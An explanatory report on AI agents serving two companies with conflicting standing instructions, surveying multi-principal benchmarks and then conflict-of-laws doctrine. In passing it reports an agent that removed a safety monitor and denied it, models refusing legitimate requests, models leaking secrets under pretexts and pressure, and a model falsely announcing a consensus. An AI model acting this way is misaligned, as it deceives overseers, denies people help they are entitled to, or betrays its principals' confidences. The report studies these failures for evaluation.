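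Instruction-hierarchy training can help by teaching a model to prefer higher-ranking instructions when instructions conflict. OpenAI had trained its GPT-4o models this way. Geng and colleagues think this explains why GPT-4o, when it pointed out a conflict, followed only the lower-ranking instruction in 0.7% of cases, compared with 38% for Llama-70B. But about half of the GPT-4o responses that pointed out a conflict satisfied neither instruction.

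Newer OpenAI models follow the Model Spec as a whole more closely than older ones. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) presented tests that measure this, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the results as a genuine and broad improvement over time. A small part of the gain comes from judging older models by newer policies. The tests also cover matters such as honesty and style, so the overall trend is only indirect evidence of how models handle conflicting instructions.

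Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI still says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. A week before the October version appeared, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. OpenAI says such gaps arise partly because no training process can cover every situation in real use. Training may well not cover two operators giving one agent contradictory standing instructions. Mowshowitz complains that many of the examples in the new version have obvious answers and do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

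Better training would better protect Birch's rule from an Alder user who tried to talk the agent out of it, but it would not help the agent choose between Alder and Birch as operators, because the ranking's only rule for that case is to obey whoever wrote last. Muses-Bench, a benchmark from Yang and colleagues, comes closer to this problem by having several people instruct one model.

### The case for having someone in charge

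OpenAI defends its ranking partly by arguing that if it instead trained models to decide which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions on everyone's behalf. Similarly, without a ranking, the agent in the shared channel would have to decide whether Alder's need for a date matters more than Birch's need for caution, and neither company could be sure of its decision in advance. Published rules make an agent more predictable and let people tell whether surprising behaviour is a fault or what the maker intended.

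A ranking also helps to make one company answerable. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes how OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the developers' limits. If Birch is the only operator and its agent wrongly promises 14 March, Alder knows whom to complain to, and Birch can correct its own instructions. With two operators, each could blame the other's wording or the programmer who loaded the files.

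These are good reasons to put someone in charge of the agent, but they do not show that it should be Birch. Alder and Birch could keep most of the benefits by writing one set of instructions together and making it the only text at operator level. These instructions might tell the agent to describe every date as provisional until a Birch manager approves it. The ranking would then protect the agreement from any employee who later typed something different. But the companies would first have to agree on the text, or at least on a rule for combining their separate policies into one verdict.

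## Tests of models that take instructions from several parties

The best test of a joint agent would give it contradictory standing instructions from two operators and record what it did. No published test appears to do this, but researchers have tested models that serve several people of different rank, represent one party while talking to another, or keep secrets in a group chat. A joint agent would need the same skills because it has to remember who asked for what and who may know what.

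### How Muses-Bench works

The broadest of these tests is Muses-Bench, on which Yang and colleagues ran 26 models. They describe an agent with N users as choosing an action, *a*, that solves this problem:

maximise w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + w_N U_N(a), with *a* chosen from F

An action might be a reply or a tool call. Each U measures how well the action serves one user, given that user's private information and authority, and each w is the weight given to that user's interests. F is the set of actions the policy permits. A policy can exclude an action that would satisfy a lower-ranking person at the expense of a higher-ranking one, or that would reveal information to someone not allowed to have it.

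The exclusions take priority over the weights. If the policy lets only Birch's people see Birch's minimum price, a reply that tells Alder "82 euros" is not in F, however much weight Alder has. The formula is less useful for deciding what to do with the project files on day 31. Suppose each company has a weight of one half. If deleting the files is worth 1 to Alder and 0 to Birch, and keeping them is worth the reverse, both actions score 0.5.

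Yang and colleagues avoid this difficulty by fixing the weights, the measures of benefit and the permitted actions in advance. They test whether models comply with an explicit policy and leave the harder question of how to balance people's interests to future work.

The benchmark has three scenarios. In the first, two to ten colleagues send the agent requests at the same time, and the agent knows each person's authority level. For example, a chief executive orders development of a new model to stop, while an engineer asks to continue and to post updates on a personal blog. In 304 cases, the agent has to say which requests it accepts. Its F1 score is twice the number of requests it rightly accepted, divided by the number it accepted plus the number it should have accepted. An agent that accepts four requests when it should have accepted only three of them scores 6/7, or about 86%. In another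 1,298 cases, the agent has to carry out the requests, which contain requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit.

In the second scenario, which has 216 cases, the agent guards a restricted resource, such as a salary database. The agent receives a list of authorised users and has up to ten rounds of conversation with them and with others, some of whom falsely claim authority, apply pressure or role-play. The privacy score is the share of unauthorised users to whom the agent discloses nothing. The utility score is the share of authorised users who get what they asked for.

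In the third scenario, which also has 216 cases, the agent has to arrange a meeting. In half the cases, everyone states their availability at the start, and in the other half, people reveal some constraints only when asked. The agent succeeds if the final time suits everyone who must attend.

Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, played the users in the second and third scenarios. Yang and colleagues assembled the characters from lists of jobs, ages, temperaments and attitudes to security. Human raters gave 60 sampled cases an average plausibility score of 4.2 out of 5, but real employees are probably less predictable. The characters also work within organisations, so no case in the benchmark involves two companies with separate instructions and no common superior.

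### Where the models failed

The table shows the scores of six of the 26 models, in per cent.

| Model | Choosing requests (F1) | Carrying them out | Privacy | Utility | Meetings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 | 87.0 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 83.0 |
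| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 | 72.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 | 41.8 |

GLM-5.3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, had the best average. Companies have since released newer models, which may do better.

The averages don't show an important difference between GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude-Sonnet-5. GPT-5.6-Sol almost never gave restricted information to the wrong person, but it failed to help about four in ten of the people entitled to it. Such an agent would keep Birch's price limit from Alder, but might also refuse to tell a Birch manager what it was. Claude-Sonnet-5 helped authorised users much more often, but gave some restricted information to about one in eleven unauthorised users.

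Claude-Sonnet-5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth. A company that tested it only with single questions would have thought it nearly perfect. Alder's buyers could keep asking about the price for months, so Birch should test an agent with long conversations before trusting it with the figure of 82 euros. In one transcript, an older model, Claude-3.5-Haiku, refused to give an unauthorised person access to a vault. After the person invented a pretext, it revealed the secret session identifier while still insisting that direct access was prohibited.

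Conflicts also made models worse at carrying out requests. GPT-5.6-Sol met 94.2% of the requirements when people's requests were compatible and 86.8% when they were not. GLM-5.3's score fell only from 94.2% to 91.2%. GPT-5.2 had a different weakness, accepting fewer than half of the requests it should have.

Arranging meetings was the hardest task, although the participants had a common goal. Even GLM-5.3 failed a fifth of the time, succeeding in 85.2% of cases when people stated their availability at the start and 75.0% when it had to ask. Success rates also fell as groups grew. Some weaker models declared agreement too early. In one case, Llama-3-70B announced a consensus on 10:30 and told a participant that this time worked for him, although he had said that he could meet on Wednesday only at 11:00 or 14:00.

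### What changes when several people speak

These tasks might be difficult even with one principal, so a low score does not prove that having several principals caused it. Yang and colleagues therefore reran parts of the benchmark with fewer speakers on Claude-Sonnet-4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-30B.

In one version of the meeting tests, a single organiser spoke for everyone, using the same calendars. This raised success rates by 15 to 32 percentage points. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 63.0% to 94.4% when availability was known at the start. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to come from keeping track of several people who speak for themselves. Alder and Birch could make the agent's task easier by having one person collect both companies' constraints before asking it for a delivery slot. The exact success rates are less certain, because they fell by 3 to 28 points when a weaker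 model played the participants.

In the tests on restricted information, the researchers also had the agent talk with one person instead of a group. All four models then served authorised users better. GPT-5.2's utility score rose from 60.3 to 99.5, so it was able to give people what they were entitled to. But its privacy score fell from 100 to 68.1 when it was alone with an attacker. Yang and colleagues think attackers in the group had made it refuse too much, while legitimate users had helped it follow the policy.

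Claude-Sonnet-4.5 showed the reverse pattern on privacy, scoring 78.3 in a group and 89.6 alone with the attacker. A good result in a shared channel is therefore weak evidence of how the same agent will behave when an Alder buyer messages it privately, and vice versa.

The researchers also tried three ways of making conflicting requests easier to handle. The first gave the agent only one top-ranking person's request. The second kept all the requests but added a register of who everyone was and a written procedure for resolving conflicts. The third removed all requests made by people below the top rank. The table shows the change in each model's accuracy in carrying out the top-ranking requests, in percentage points.

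| Model | One request alone | Written procedure | Lower-ranked requests removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | −7.1 | −5.8 | not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.3 | +3.4 | not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini | +5.8 | −4.0 | +15.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | +11.0 | +7.3 | −5.2 |

Chance could explain both of GPT-5.2's changes, GPT-4o-mini's fall and Qwen3-30B's fall. The other changes are probably real, but some are improvements and others are declines. The written procedure helped Qwen3-30B and made Claude-Sonnet-4.5 worse. Removing requests simplified GPT-4o-mini's task, but Yang and colleagues suggest that it can also remove context the model needs. If Alder and Birch agree on a procedure for conflicts, they should therefore check that it helps the model they use.

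Job titles can also affect whose instructions an agent follows. In another variation, the researchers often gave the highest authority to a junior employee or an intern and told the agent that authority depended on who owned the task. Three models followed the stated authority about as well as before, but Claude-Sonnet-4.5 scored 6.7 points lower. If Alder sent a director to the channel and Birch sent a scheduling clerk, an agent influenced by titles might defer to the director about dates that only the clerk could approve.

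### Loyalty to one side

An agent that represents only Birch still has to talk to Alder without giving away Birch's position. Li and Shi, whose used-car seller had a secret minimum price, built a 75-item benchmark called PrincipalBench to test this. Another model plays the other party and probes, flatters or pressures the agent. Five kinds of item test whether the agent gives away its principal's position or mishandles confidences. A sixth consists of reasonable requests from the principal, so an agent cannot do well by refusing everything.

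Li and Shi ran 13 models on 36 of the items, with three system prompts and five repetitions. Nine models harmed their principal in fewer than 20% of cases. Three did so in more than half: GPT-5-mini in 53.6%, GPT-5 in 71.1% and Qwen3.5-27B in 75.3%. These three refused a legitimate request in 67% of cases and revealed a secret in 3%. The nine better models refused a legitimate request in 14% of cases and revealed a secret in 12%. On 24 new items, the better group revealed a secret more often, in 18% of cases.

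One of the system prompts gave the agent seven rules for staying loyal, such as treating the other party as a stranger whose claims it could not verify, and never offering the principal's private limit as a public position. In a single run, the rules reduced Qwen3-32B's rate of harm from 25% to 12% but raised GPT-5-mini's from 44% to 76%. They also made an agent suspicious of its own principal. In a small test of this problem, the agent wrongly refused in 9 of 12 cases, but in only 3 when the researchers labelled each message as coming from the principal or a third party.

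A joint agent could not treat Alder as an outside party, because Alder is also one of its principals. The label would have to identify which principal was speaking and which secrets belonged to the other.

Li and Shi also trained small models to be more loyal, and found that models that became better at keeping secrets tended to become less helpful, and vice versa. They believe this is a structural limit. They also cite Anthropic's report that training Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and resistance to adversarial agents inadvertently contributed to dishonesty. Anthropic removed that training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

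These experiments show a real trade-off, but five failed attempts to avoid it do not prove that it is unavoidable. GLM-5.3 scored above 90 for both privacy and utility on Muses-Bench, although it had the advantage of a list of authorised users. Li also works for Pine AI, a company that sells agents of this kind. A later benchmark, *Loyal Agents* (2026), has 10,298 samples covering bargaining, complaints and financial advice, but it too tests loyalty to one principal at a time.

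### Secrets in group chats and shared memory

*MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models keep secrets in a shared channel, where everyone can read the agent's answers. It uses 562 synthetic workplace conversations in which an assistant speaks for one employee among co-workers. The assistant knows something sensitive about that employee, such as a health problem, and a colleague asks a reasonable question about work.

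The researchers compared a group chat with a private reply to the same question, and in both cases told the assistant who should not learn the secret. Six of the seven models leaked it more often in the group chat. GPT-5.5's leak rate rose from 14.2% to 26.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 9.9% to 23.5%. These assistants were protecting only one person's information, whereas a joint agent would have to protect two companies' secrets.

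Such an agent would also need to remember past work without repeating it to the wrong people. *GateMem* (2026) tests memory that several principals write to and read, in settings such as offices and hospitals. When GPT-5.4 had the full history of an office in its context, it answered 89.6% of legitimate questions correctly, but mishandled 33.9% of the requests it should have refused or answered only in part. A system that searched the history and took account of access rules mishandled 19.9% of those requests, but answered 76.0% of legitimate questions correctly.

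The benchmark also checks whether an agent stops using information that someone has asked it to delete. With the full office history, GPT-5.4 failed this check in 4.5% of cases. However, the test covers only what the agent reveals. An agent that claimed to have no memory of Alder's project files would pass even if the files were still on a server, in breach of Alder's 30-day rule.

### A governance layer around the model

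Since models do not follow access rules reliably, software around the model could enforce some of them. Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, built such a layer and tested it on the first two Muses-Bench scenarios. It works in four steps:

1. Ordinary code looks up each person's authority and permissions before the model runs.
2. A model call plans how to treat each person, but cannot change anyone's authority or permissions.
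3. A separate model call writes each person's reply, without seeing the other people's conversations.
4. Code checks the replies. It replaces any that contain forbidden text with a standard refusal, and sends back any that break a checkable requirement, such as a required closing phrase.

The layer made all four models tested more useful to authorised people. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's utility rose from 59.7% to 98.9%, and GPT-4.1-nano's from 25.7% to 58.9%. GPT-4.1-nano also met 78.1% of the top-ranking users' requirements when requests conflicted, up from 30.9%. The layer needs many more model calls, but they run in parallel, so it took 11% less time than the ordinary arrangement in a test with DeepSeek.

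Fan and colleagues also report perfect privacy for every model. The design largely guarantees this result, because the final check blocks any reply to an unauthorised person that contains a listed secret, and the scoring program looks for leaks by searching for the same text. If the list contained "82 euros", a reply saying that Birch "could go a little above eighty" would pass both checks. Writing the replies separately did little for secrecy, since DeepSeek's privacy score before the final check was 93.2%, compared with 92.6% without the layer. The gain in usefulness probably comes from the separate calls and from stating in each one whether its user is authorised. It cannot come from the final check, which only blocks replies in that scenario.

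Alder and Birch could use such a layer to enforce rules they had already agreed on, but it would not resolve a true conflict between the two companies. Fan and colleagues require the agent to meet all the core goals of the highest-ranking users. If the companies rank equally, no action meets both companies' rules on the project files. They could rank one company above the other, but that would mean settling the dispute before the software ran.

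### The nearest tests to two operators

The Muses-Bench results on restricted information apply better to Alder and Birch than the results on conflicting requests do. Birch can list who may see its minimum price, and Alder can list who may see its budget. The results on conflicting requests depend on a ranking, which the two companies don't have. The meeting scenario has no ranking either, but everyone in it at least wants a meeting.

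*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) comes closest to testing what happens when a programmer pastes two companies' rules into one system message. It tested 14 models with downloadable weights. In one experiment, the system message contained an operator's policy and a workspace configuration file, which gave incompatible instructions about, for example, how to write field names or where to save a file. When a model followed one of the two, it usually followed the first. It followed the second only 11% to 36% of the time, depending on the model and whether it reasoned before answering.

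The label "operator policy" may have contributed to this, but position clearly mattered too. When the researchers put a user's instruction and a saved note in one message, in both orders, the models followed whichever came first 72% to 95% of the time. When the two were in separate messages, the models followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time. If the same holds for two companies' instructions, Alder would benefit from coming first in a shared message, but might lose that advantage if each company's instructions were in a separate message.

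The models that Laddha and colleagues tested seldom pointed out a conflict, like the older models that Geng and colleagues tested. At most 2.9% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged. The instructions were short and their two sources belonged to one deployment, so the experiment cannot show how a model would treat two companies with opposing interests.

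Alder and Birch might instead agree on a detailed ranking that puts Birch's rule on delivery dates above Alder's, but Alder's rule on its own files above Birch's. The model would then have to apply more levels of priority than most tests use. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) introduced a benchmark with up to 12 priority levels, which the agent can see. According to *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026), the best of ten models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached only 42.7% accuracy. GPT-5.4 reached 39.5%, although it scored above 99% on tests with two levels.

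One experiment had a model serve two parties of equal standing, with encouraging results. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, recruited 344 people to negotiate in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment, GPT-4.1 joined after a pair reached a deal. It interviewed the buyer and the seller separately and in confidence, then proposed a revised deal that would take effect only if both accepted it.

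Both did so in 65 of 75 pairs. People who had this help rated their satisfaction with the final deal at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for those without it, though the attention of being interviewed may explain some of the difference. The model left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 pairs and mostly added terms such as when to pay and who would handle the transfer.

No ranking was necessary because either person could reject the proposal and keep the original deal. Alder and Birch could use a similar procedure for the details of a delivery contract once they had settled the price. Telling the model about the 82 and 100 euros before then would be riskier, and Yang and Nyarko did not measure whether its proposals revealed what people had told it. The buyers and sellers in their study gave the model no standing instructions, so it never had to choose between two sets of rules.

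*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants that involve other people, lists conflicts among several principals as a subject for future work. Researchers could run a direct test fairly easily by loading Alder's and Birch's instructions as separate operator messages, swapping their order, and seeing whether the agent deletes the project files, keeps them or alerts both companies. Scoring the result would be harder, because somebody would first have to decide whose rule should apply.

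## Choosing one organisation's rules: lessons from the conflict of laws

When a dispute touches two countries, or two American states, with different laws, the court has to choose which law to apply. Lawyers call the principles for choosing the *conflict of laws*, or private international law. Brainerd Currie's *Notes on Methods and Objectives in the Conflict of Laws* (1959) describes the central problem as deciding which state's interest should yield. Currie pointed out that this problem would not arise under a single world government or if all states had the same laws. Alder and Birch are in a similar position because they have different policies and no authority above them.

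The comparison treats each company as a state and its policies as that state's laws. It also helps to separate who decides from whose rule the decider applies. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) makes this point about AI systems that work on legal cases, which must not confuse a court's power to hear a case with the law the court then applies. Birch may run the agent and so control what it does, but the agent could still apply Alder's rule to Alder's files, just as a Californian court can apply Nevada law.

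Two of the companies' disputes are good tests of the courts' methods: Alder's demand for a firm delivery date that no Birch manager has approved, and the clash over the project files on day 31.

### The place of the event

American courts once chose which law to apply mainly by where events had happened. Under the original Restatement of Conflict of Laws, a summary of the law published in 1934, a court applied the law of the place where the last event needed to create a claim occurred. *Excerpts from the 2nd Restatement* explains that this event was the injury in an accident case and, when the validity of a contract was at issue, the final act that made the agreement binding. The theory was that a right arose under the law of one place and that courts everywhere else should then enforce it.

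Suppose the agent promises 14 March, the batch comes late, and a hired crane stands idle in Alder's yard. The loss happens at Alder, so Alder's rule applies and the agent was right to give a firm date. This result is strange because Birch's rule would have prevented the loss.

For the files, the relevant event is the deletion, which happens wherever the files are stored. The agent keeps them for three years if they are in Birch's account but deletes them after 30 days if somebody moves them to Alder's, regardless of either company's reasons for its rule.

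The second Restatement dropped this method because the place of injury sometimes had little to do with the dispute. Wrongs such as fraud, defamation and invasion of privacy also often have no single place of injury. A message in a shared channel has the same problem, since people in both companies read it at once. *Smart Contracts and Conflict of Laws* (2026), a thesis on automated transactions, argues that distributed ledgers also disrupt tests such as the place of performance.

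### The most significant relationship

Under the second Restatement, a court looks for the state with the most significant relationship to the parties and to what happened. It starts from a list of connections:

- **For wrongs such as accidents (section 145):** the places of the injury and of the conduct that caused it, the parties' homes and places of business, and the centre of any relationship between them.
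- **For contracts in which the parties chose no law (section 188):** the places of contracting, negotiation and performance, the location of the subject matter, and again the parties' homes and places of business.

The court judges how much each of these matters to the issue in dispute, rather than simply counting them. Section 6 lists seven considerations to guide it, including the policies of the states involved, the parties' justified expectations, predictability, and how easily a court can find out and apply the law.

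Alder and Birch negotiate in a shared channel, so the place of negotiation favours neither. But Birch has the closer connection to the delivery date, because it has to make the parts and will owe whatever the agent promises. If Alder's people know that Birch's managers approve dates, they also can't justifiably expect a firm date without that approval.

Each company is most closely connected to the files it wrote. The agent would therefore delete Alder's drawings after 30 days and keep Birch's test reports for three years. It is not obvious whose rule should apply to a thread that people from both companies wrote in.

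Because the court considers each issue separately, it may apply one state's law to one issue and another state's law to the next. Lawyers call this *dépeçage*, French for cutting something into pieces. Under this approach, Birch's rules would govern the delivery date and Alder's rules would govern Alder's own drawings.

The method is flexible but hard to check. Currie complained in *The Disinterested Third State* (1963) that nobody can objectively prove or refute a claim that one state has the most significant relationship. Two language models could weigh the same connections differently, and Alder and Birch would have no good way to tell which was right.

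*Tentative Draft No. 3* (2022), part of the American Law Institute's work on a third Restatement, is a newer version that starts with a more practical question, whether the laws conflict at all. They conflict only if both cover the facts and they direct different outcomes on a particular issue. If they do, the court then decides which has priority. For example, if Alder only wanted a full answer about delivery, the agent could describe 14 March as unconfirmed and would not have to choose between the organisations' rules.

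### Interest analysis

Currie thought that courts would be better off without choice-of-law rules. He wanted judges to interpret the competing laws, as they interpret any statute, and find out what each was for. His method has five steps, in which the *forum* is the state whose court is hearing the case:

1. The court normally applies the forum's own law.
2. If somebody suggests using another state's law, the court identifies the policy behind the forum's law and asks whether the forum has a legitimate interest in applying it to this case.
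3. If necessary, the court does the same for the other state.
4. If only the other state has an interest, the court applies that state's law.
5. If the forum has an interest, the court applies the forum's law, even if the other state has an interest too.

One of Currie's examples is a married woman in Massachusetts who guarantees her husband's debts to a merchant in Maine. One state lets married women make such contracts and the other does not. If Massachusetts is the state that does not, it has an interest in protecting the wife, and Maine has an interest in its merchant getting paid. A case like this, where both states have an interest in applying their own law, is a *true conflict*.

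If Maine has the protective law, the two states' laws still differ, but Maine gains nothing by protecting a Massachusetts woman against its own merchant. Only one state has an interest, so this is a *false conflict*. A court that mechanically applied the law of the place of contracting might still void the guarantee, which would harm Massachusetts's interest without serving any interest of Maine's.

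This distinction can resolve the retention dispute. Suppose Alder deletes project data after 30 days to limit what a thief could steal from its systems, and Birch keeps records for three years to prove what it delivered. If each company has its own copy, Birch doesn't need Alder's copy and Alder's systems don't contain Birch's. Only one company has an interest in each copy, so the conflict is false and each company can apply its own rule to its own copy.

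That conclusion depends on Alder's purpose. If Alder wants no copies of its drawings to exist after the project, it has an interest in Birch's copy too, and there is a true conflict over that copy. There is also a true conflict if the companies share a single copy. The agent cannot tell Alder's purpose from the words "delete project data after 30 days", so it would help if Alder wrote its reason next to the rule.

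The delivery dispute is more likely to be a true conflict. Alder needs a firm date so that its planners can book cranes and staff. Birch does not want to be bound to a date that its factory cannot meet. Both purposes apply to the same answer, and any promise in it must be the same for both companies.

Currie later advised courts to look again before accepting that a conflict was true. He praised *Bernkrant v. Fowler*, a Californian judgment about a statute that protected dead people's estates from false claims of oral promises to make a will. The court could have applied the statute to every estate under administration in California, but it decided that the statute's purpose did not require this, and so avoided a conflict with Nevada's law. Alder might similarly accept that its planners can wait an hour for a Birch manager, but the conflict remains if the crane company needs an answer in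 ten minutes.

In Currie's other example of restraint, Nebraska at first refused to enforce out-of-state loans with interest rates above its own limit, but later enforced those made under similar laws. Its policy was to keep rates within a reasonable range, which did not require an exact figure. Alder might likewise accept 45 days instead of 30, although three years would be a much bigger concession.

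If a court still finds a true conflict after this second look, Currie would have it apply its own state's law. He argued that judges lack the information and the democratic authority to rank the legitimate interests of two states. He conceded that probably nobody had accepted this solution without reservations.

In a shared channel, the closest equivalent to a forum is the company that runs the agent. Birch's agent would therefore refuse to promise 14 March, while Alder's would promise it. Today's workplace products largely work this way, since one company's settings govern each agent. Currie's rule does not resolve the conflict for a joint agent, which belongs to both companies.

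Sometimes neither state has an interest in applying its law. Currie called such a case *unprovided for*. Suppose a haulage firm's public brochure ends up in the project folder. The wording of both retention rules covers it, but it contains nothing that a thief would want from Alder and nothing that Birch needs to prove a delivery. Currie would apply the forum's law simply because that is convenient. *The Return of the Unprovided-For Case* (Green, 2017) describes such cases as an embarrassment for interest analysis, because no state's law seems to apply. *Rethinking Conflicts* (1999) goes further and calls both the unprovided-for case and the false conflict myths. An agent deciding what to do with the brochure can still use any convenient default.

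### Comparative impairment

In 1963 William Baxter, another American law professor, proposed a different way to resolve true conflicts. According to *Second Generation Law and Economics of Conflict of Laws*, he argued that a judge should apply the law of the state whose policy would be harmed most if its law were not applied.

California's highest court adopted this test in a case against Harrah's Club, a Nevada casino. The casino had advertised in California and served a Californian couple until they were obviously drunk. On the drive home, they hit a motorcyclist, Richard Bernhard, on a California road. California allowed victims to sue a bar in such cases, but Nevada did not.

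In *Bernhard v. Harrah's Club* (Sullivan, 1976), a unanimous court applied Californian law because California could not reasonably protect people on its roads if it exempted bars across the border that sought Californian customers. Nevada would lose less, since it already made serving drunk people a crime and only businesses that actively solicited Californians would face the extra cost. Sullivan stressed that the test compares how widely each state's policy needs to apply, not which policy is wiser.

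In the delivery dispute, Birch would probably suffer more from having its rule set aside. The agent could then make unapproved promises to a customer, which the rule exists to prevent. Setting aside Alder's rule would mean that the engineer waits for a manager. The answer might change if Birch's managers routinely took a week to reply, because Alder could then hardly plan.

The retention dispute is less clear when there is only one copy. Deleting the files on day 31 would permanently destroy Birch's evidence, while keeping them would breach Alder's limit for almost three years. The agent might do the least damage by keeping the order confirmations Birch needs and deleting Alder's drawings, which Birch does not need.

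A later California case supports this kind of accommodation. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), a brokerage's staff in Georgia had recorded calls with California clients without telling them. Georgia required consent from only one person on a call, while California required it from everyone. The Supreme Court of California applied California law, because otherwise firms could avoid the state's privacy policy by taking calls elsewhere. Georgia would lose little, since the firm could still record every call if it told clients at the start. But the court refused to award damages for past calls, because the firm might reasonably have relied on Georgia's law.

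The court called this a true conflict, even though the firm could have complied with both laws by making a short announcement. The firm had not made one, and judges have to deal with what people have already done. An agent chooses before it acts, so it can look for an action that satisfies both companies, and it faces a true conflict only if none is available. The refusal of damages also suggests that when Alder and Birch settle a clash, they could sensibly apply the answer from then on without blaming each other for what the agent did before.

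Kanowitz, in *Comparative Impairment and Better Law*, objects that the test is so imprecise and easy to manipulate that it hardly differs from picking the law a judge thinks better. An agent would be even easier to manipulate if it relied on the companies' own accounts of how badly they would suffer.

### Choice by the parties

Businesses can avoid much of this uncertainty by stating in their contract which law governs it. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 593/2008* (2008), usually called Rome I, treats this freedom as a cornerstone of its system for deciding which law applies. Article 3 lets the parties choose a law for all or part of the contract and change their choice later. The second Restatement also recognises such choices, within limits.

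Alder and Birch could likewise agree to let Birch's rule govern delivery dates and each company's rule govern its own files. If they chose nothing, Rome I's default for sales of goods would be the law of the seller's country, unless the contract was manifestly more closely connected with another country. By analogy, Birch's rules would apply to both disputes, though Alder could argue that its own drawings were a clear exception.

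Article 9 limits the parties' freedom by protecting *overriding mandatory provisions*, which are rules that a country regards as crucial for safeguarding its public interests. A court can always apply its own country's overriding mandatory provisions, whatever law the parties chose. It may also give effect to those of the country where the contract must be performed, if they make that performance unlawful. Under Rome I, courts should read the category narrowly.

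A strong preference does not make a company's rule an overriding provision. Alder can bargain away its 30-day deletion period if it chose the period to save storage costs, but not if a public law of this kind requires the deletion. The companies could still borrow the idea by each reserving a few rules that no later choice can displace, such as Birch's ban on revealing its minimum of 82 euros. The lists would have to be short, because long ones would leave little covered by the companies' agreement.

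Choosing a law can create a further problem, which lawyers call *renvoi*, when one system's rules refer back to the other. Suppose that under Alder's retention policy, staff follow the supplier's policy for shared files, and under Birch's they follow the customer's. An agent that took both literally would go back and forth without deciding. Under Article 20 of Rome I, courts generally avoid this by applying the chosen country's ordinary rules and ignoring its rules for choosing a law. Similarly, if the companies had chosen Birch's retention policy, the agent would apply its three-year rule and ignore the reference back to Alder.

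The table shows how the methods would answer the two disputes.

| Method | A firm date that nobody has approved | Project files on day 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the event | Alder's rule, if Alder suffers the loss | The rule of the company whose account holds the files |
| Most significant relationship | Probably Birch's rule | Each company's rule for the files it wrote; unclear for joint threads |
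| Interest analysis | True conflict: the rule of the company that runs the agent; no answer for a joint agent | Separate copies: usually a false conflict, so each company's own rule. One shared copy: true conflict, as for the date |
| Comparative impairment | Probably Birch's rule, unless its managers are very slow | One shared copy: unclear; perhaps keep order records and delete drawings |
| Choice by the parties | The rule they chose | The rule they chose, subject to overriding laws |
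| Rome I's default for sales | Birch's rule, as the seller | Birch's rule, unless the files are manifestly closer to Alder |

Several methods favour Birch on the delivery date, but for different reasons. Currie noticed the same pattern among his fellow scholars, who often agreed on the result of a case but disagreed about why it was right. The methods' answers on retention vary more, and most depend on who holds which copy.

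### Where the analogy is weak

Legislatures publish their laws and often debate them in public, so judges have some evidence of what each law is for. Birch's policy, by contrast, may be a single confidential sentence that a manager can change tomorrow. Even with laws, Brilmayer and Seidell ask in *Jurisdictional Realism* how one state's courts can decide how far another state's law reaches when they have no authority to settle its meaning. An agent likewise has no authority to settle what Alder's policy means, but it can ask the policy's author, which courts can rarely do with a law.

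Private rules can still bind people who have agreed to them. According to a comment in the second Restatement, parties may incorporate outside material into a contract by referring to it, and Rome I leaves them free to do this with a non-State body of law. A contract between Alder and Birch could incorporate Birch's delivery policy in the same way.

Online platforms already rely heavily on their own rules. Gradoni and Ortolani's *Applicable Law in Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement* examines which rules should govern disputes about platforms' decisions under the EU's Digital Services Act. It cites research finding that about 99.8% of content moderation decisions respond to alleged breaches of the platform's own terms. But a platform's users have accepted its terms, whereas joining a channel does not mean that Alder has accepted Birch's internal policy.

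A bigger weakness is that the channel has no neutral court. Baxter looked to the federal courts to umpire between American states. The nearest equivalent for Alder and Birch is the platform vendor, which decides whose settings load and how the model ranks instructions. Currie described cases before the court of a third state with no interest in either law as a neglected difficulty for his method. The vendor is in a worse position than such a court because it has its own interests. It may favour the company that pays for the agent, and it will want to limit its liability.

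People could still take a dispute to a court or arbitrator afterwards, but a ruling cannot restore a file that the agent deleted on day 31. *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, from the arbitration provider AAA-ICDR, introduces a paper by AAA-ICDR's president, Bridget McCormack, and the law professor David Hoffman. The paper covers disputes over what an agent agreed to, on whose authority and under which jurisdiction. AAA-ICDR would gain business from more arbitration, but those questions need answers.

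An agent also has to choose quickly. In *Kearney*, the trial court and the Court of Appeal favoured Georgia's law before the Supreme Court of California chose California's. If trained judges with written arguments and plenty of time could disagree, an agent with a few seconds and two short policies will not reliably find the right answer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that an agent may know the law but never face a legal sanction. The companies would have to correct its mistakes themselves.

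### Choosing before the question arises

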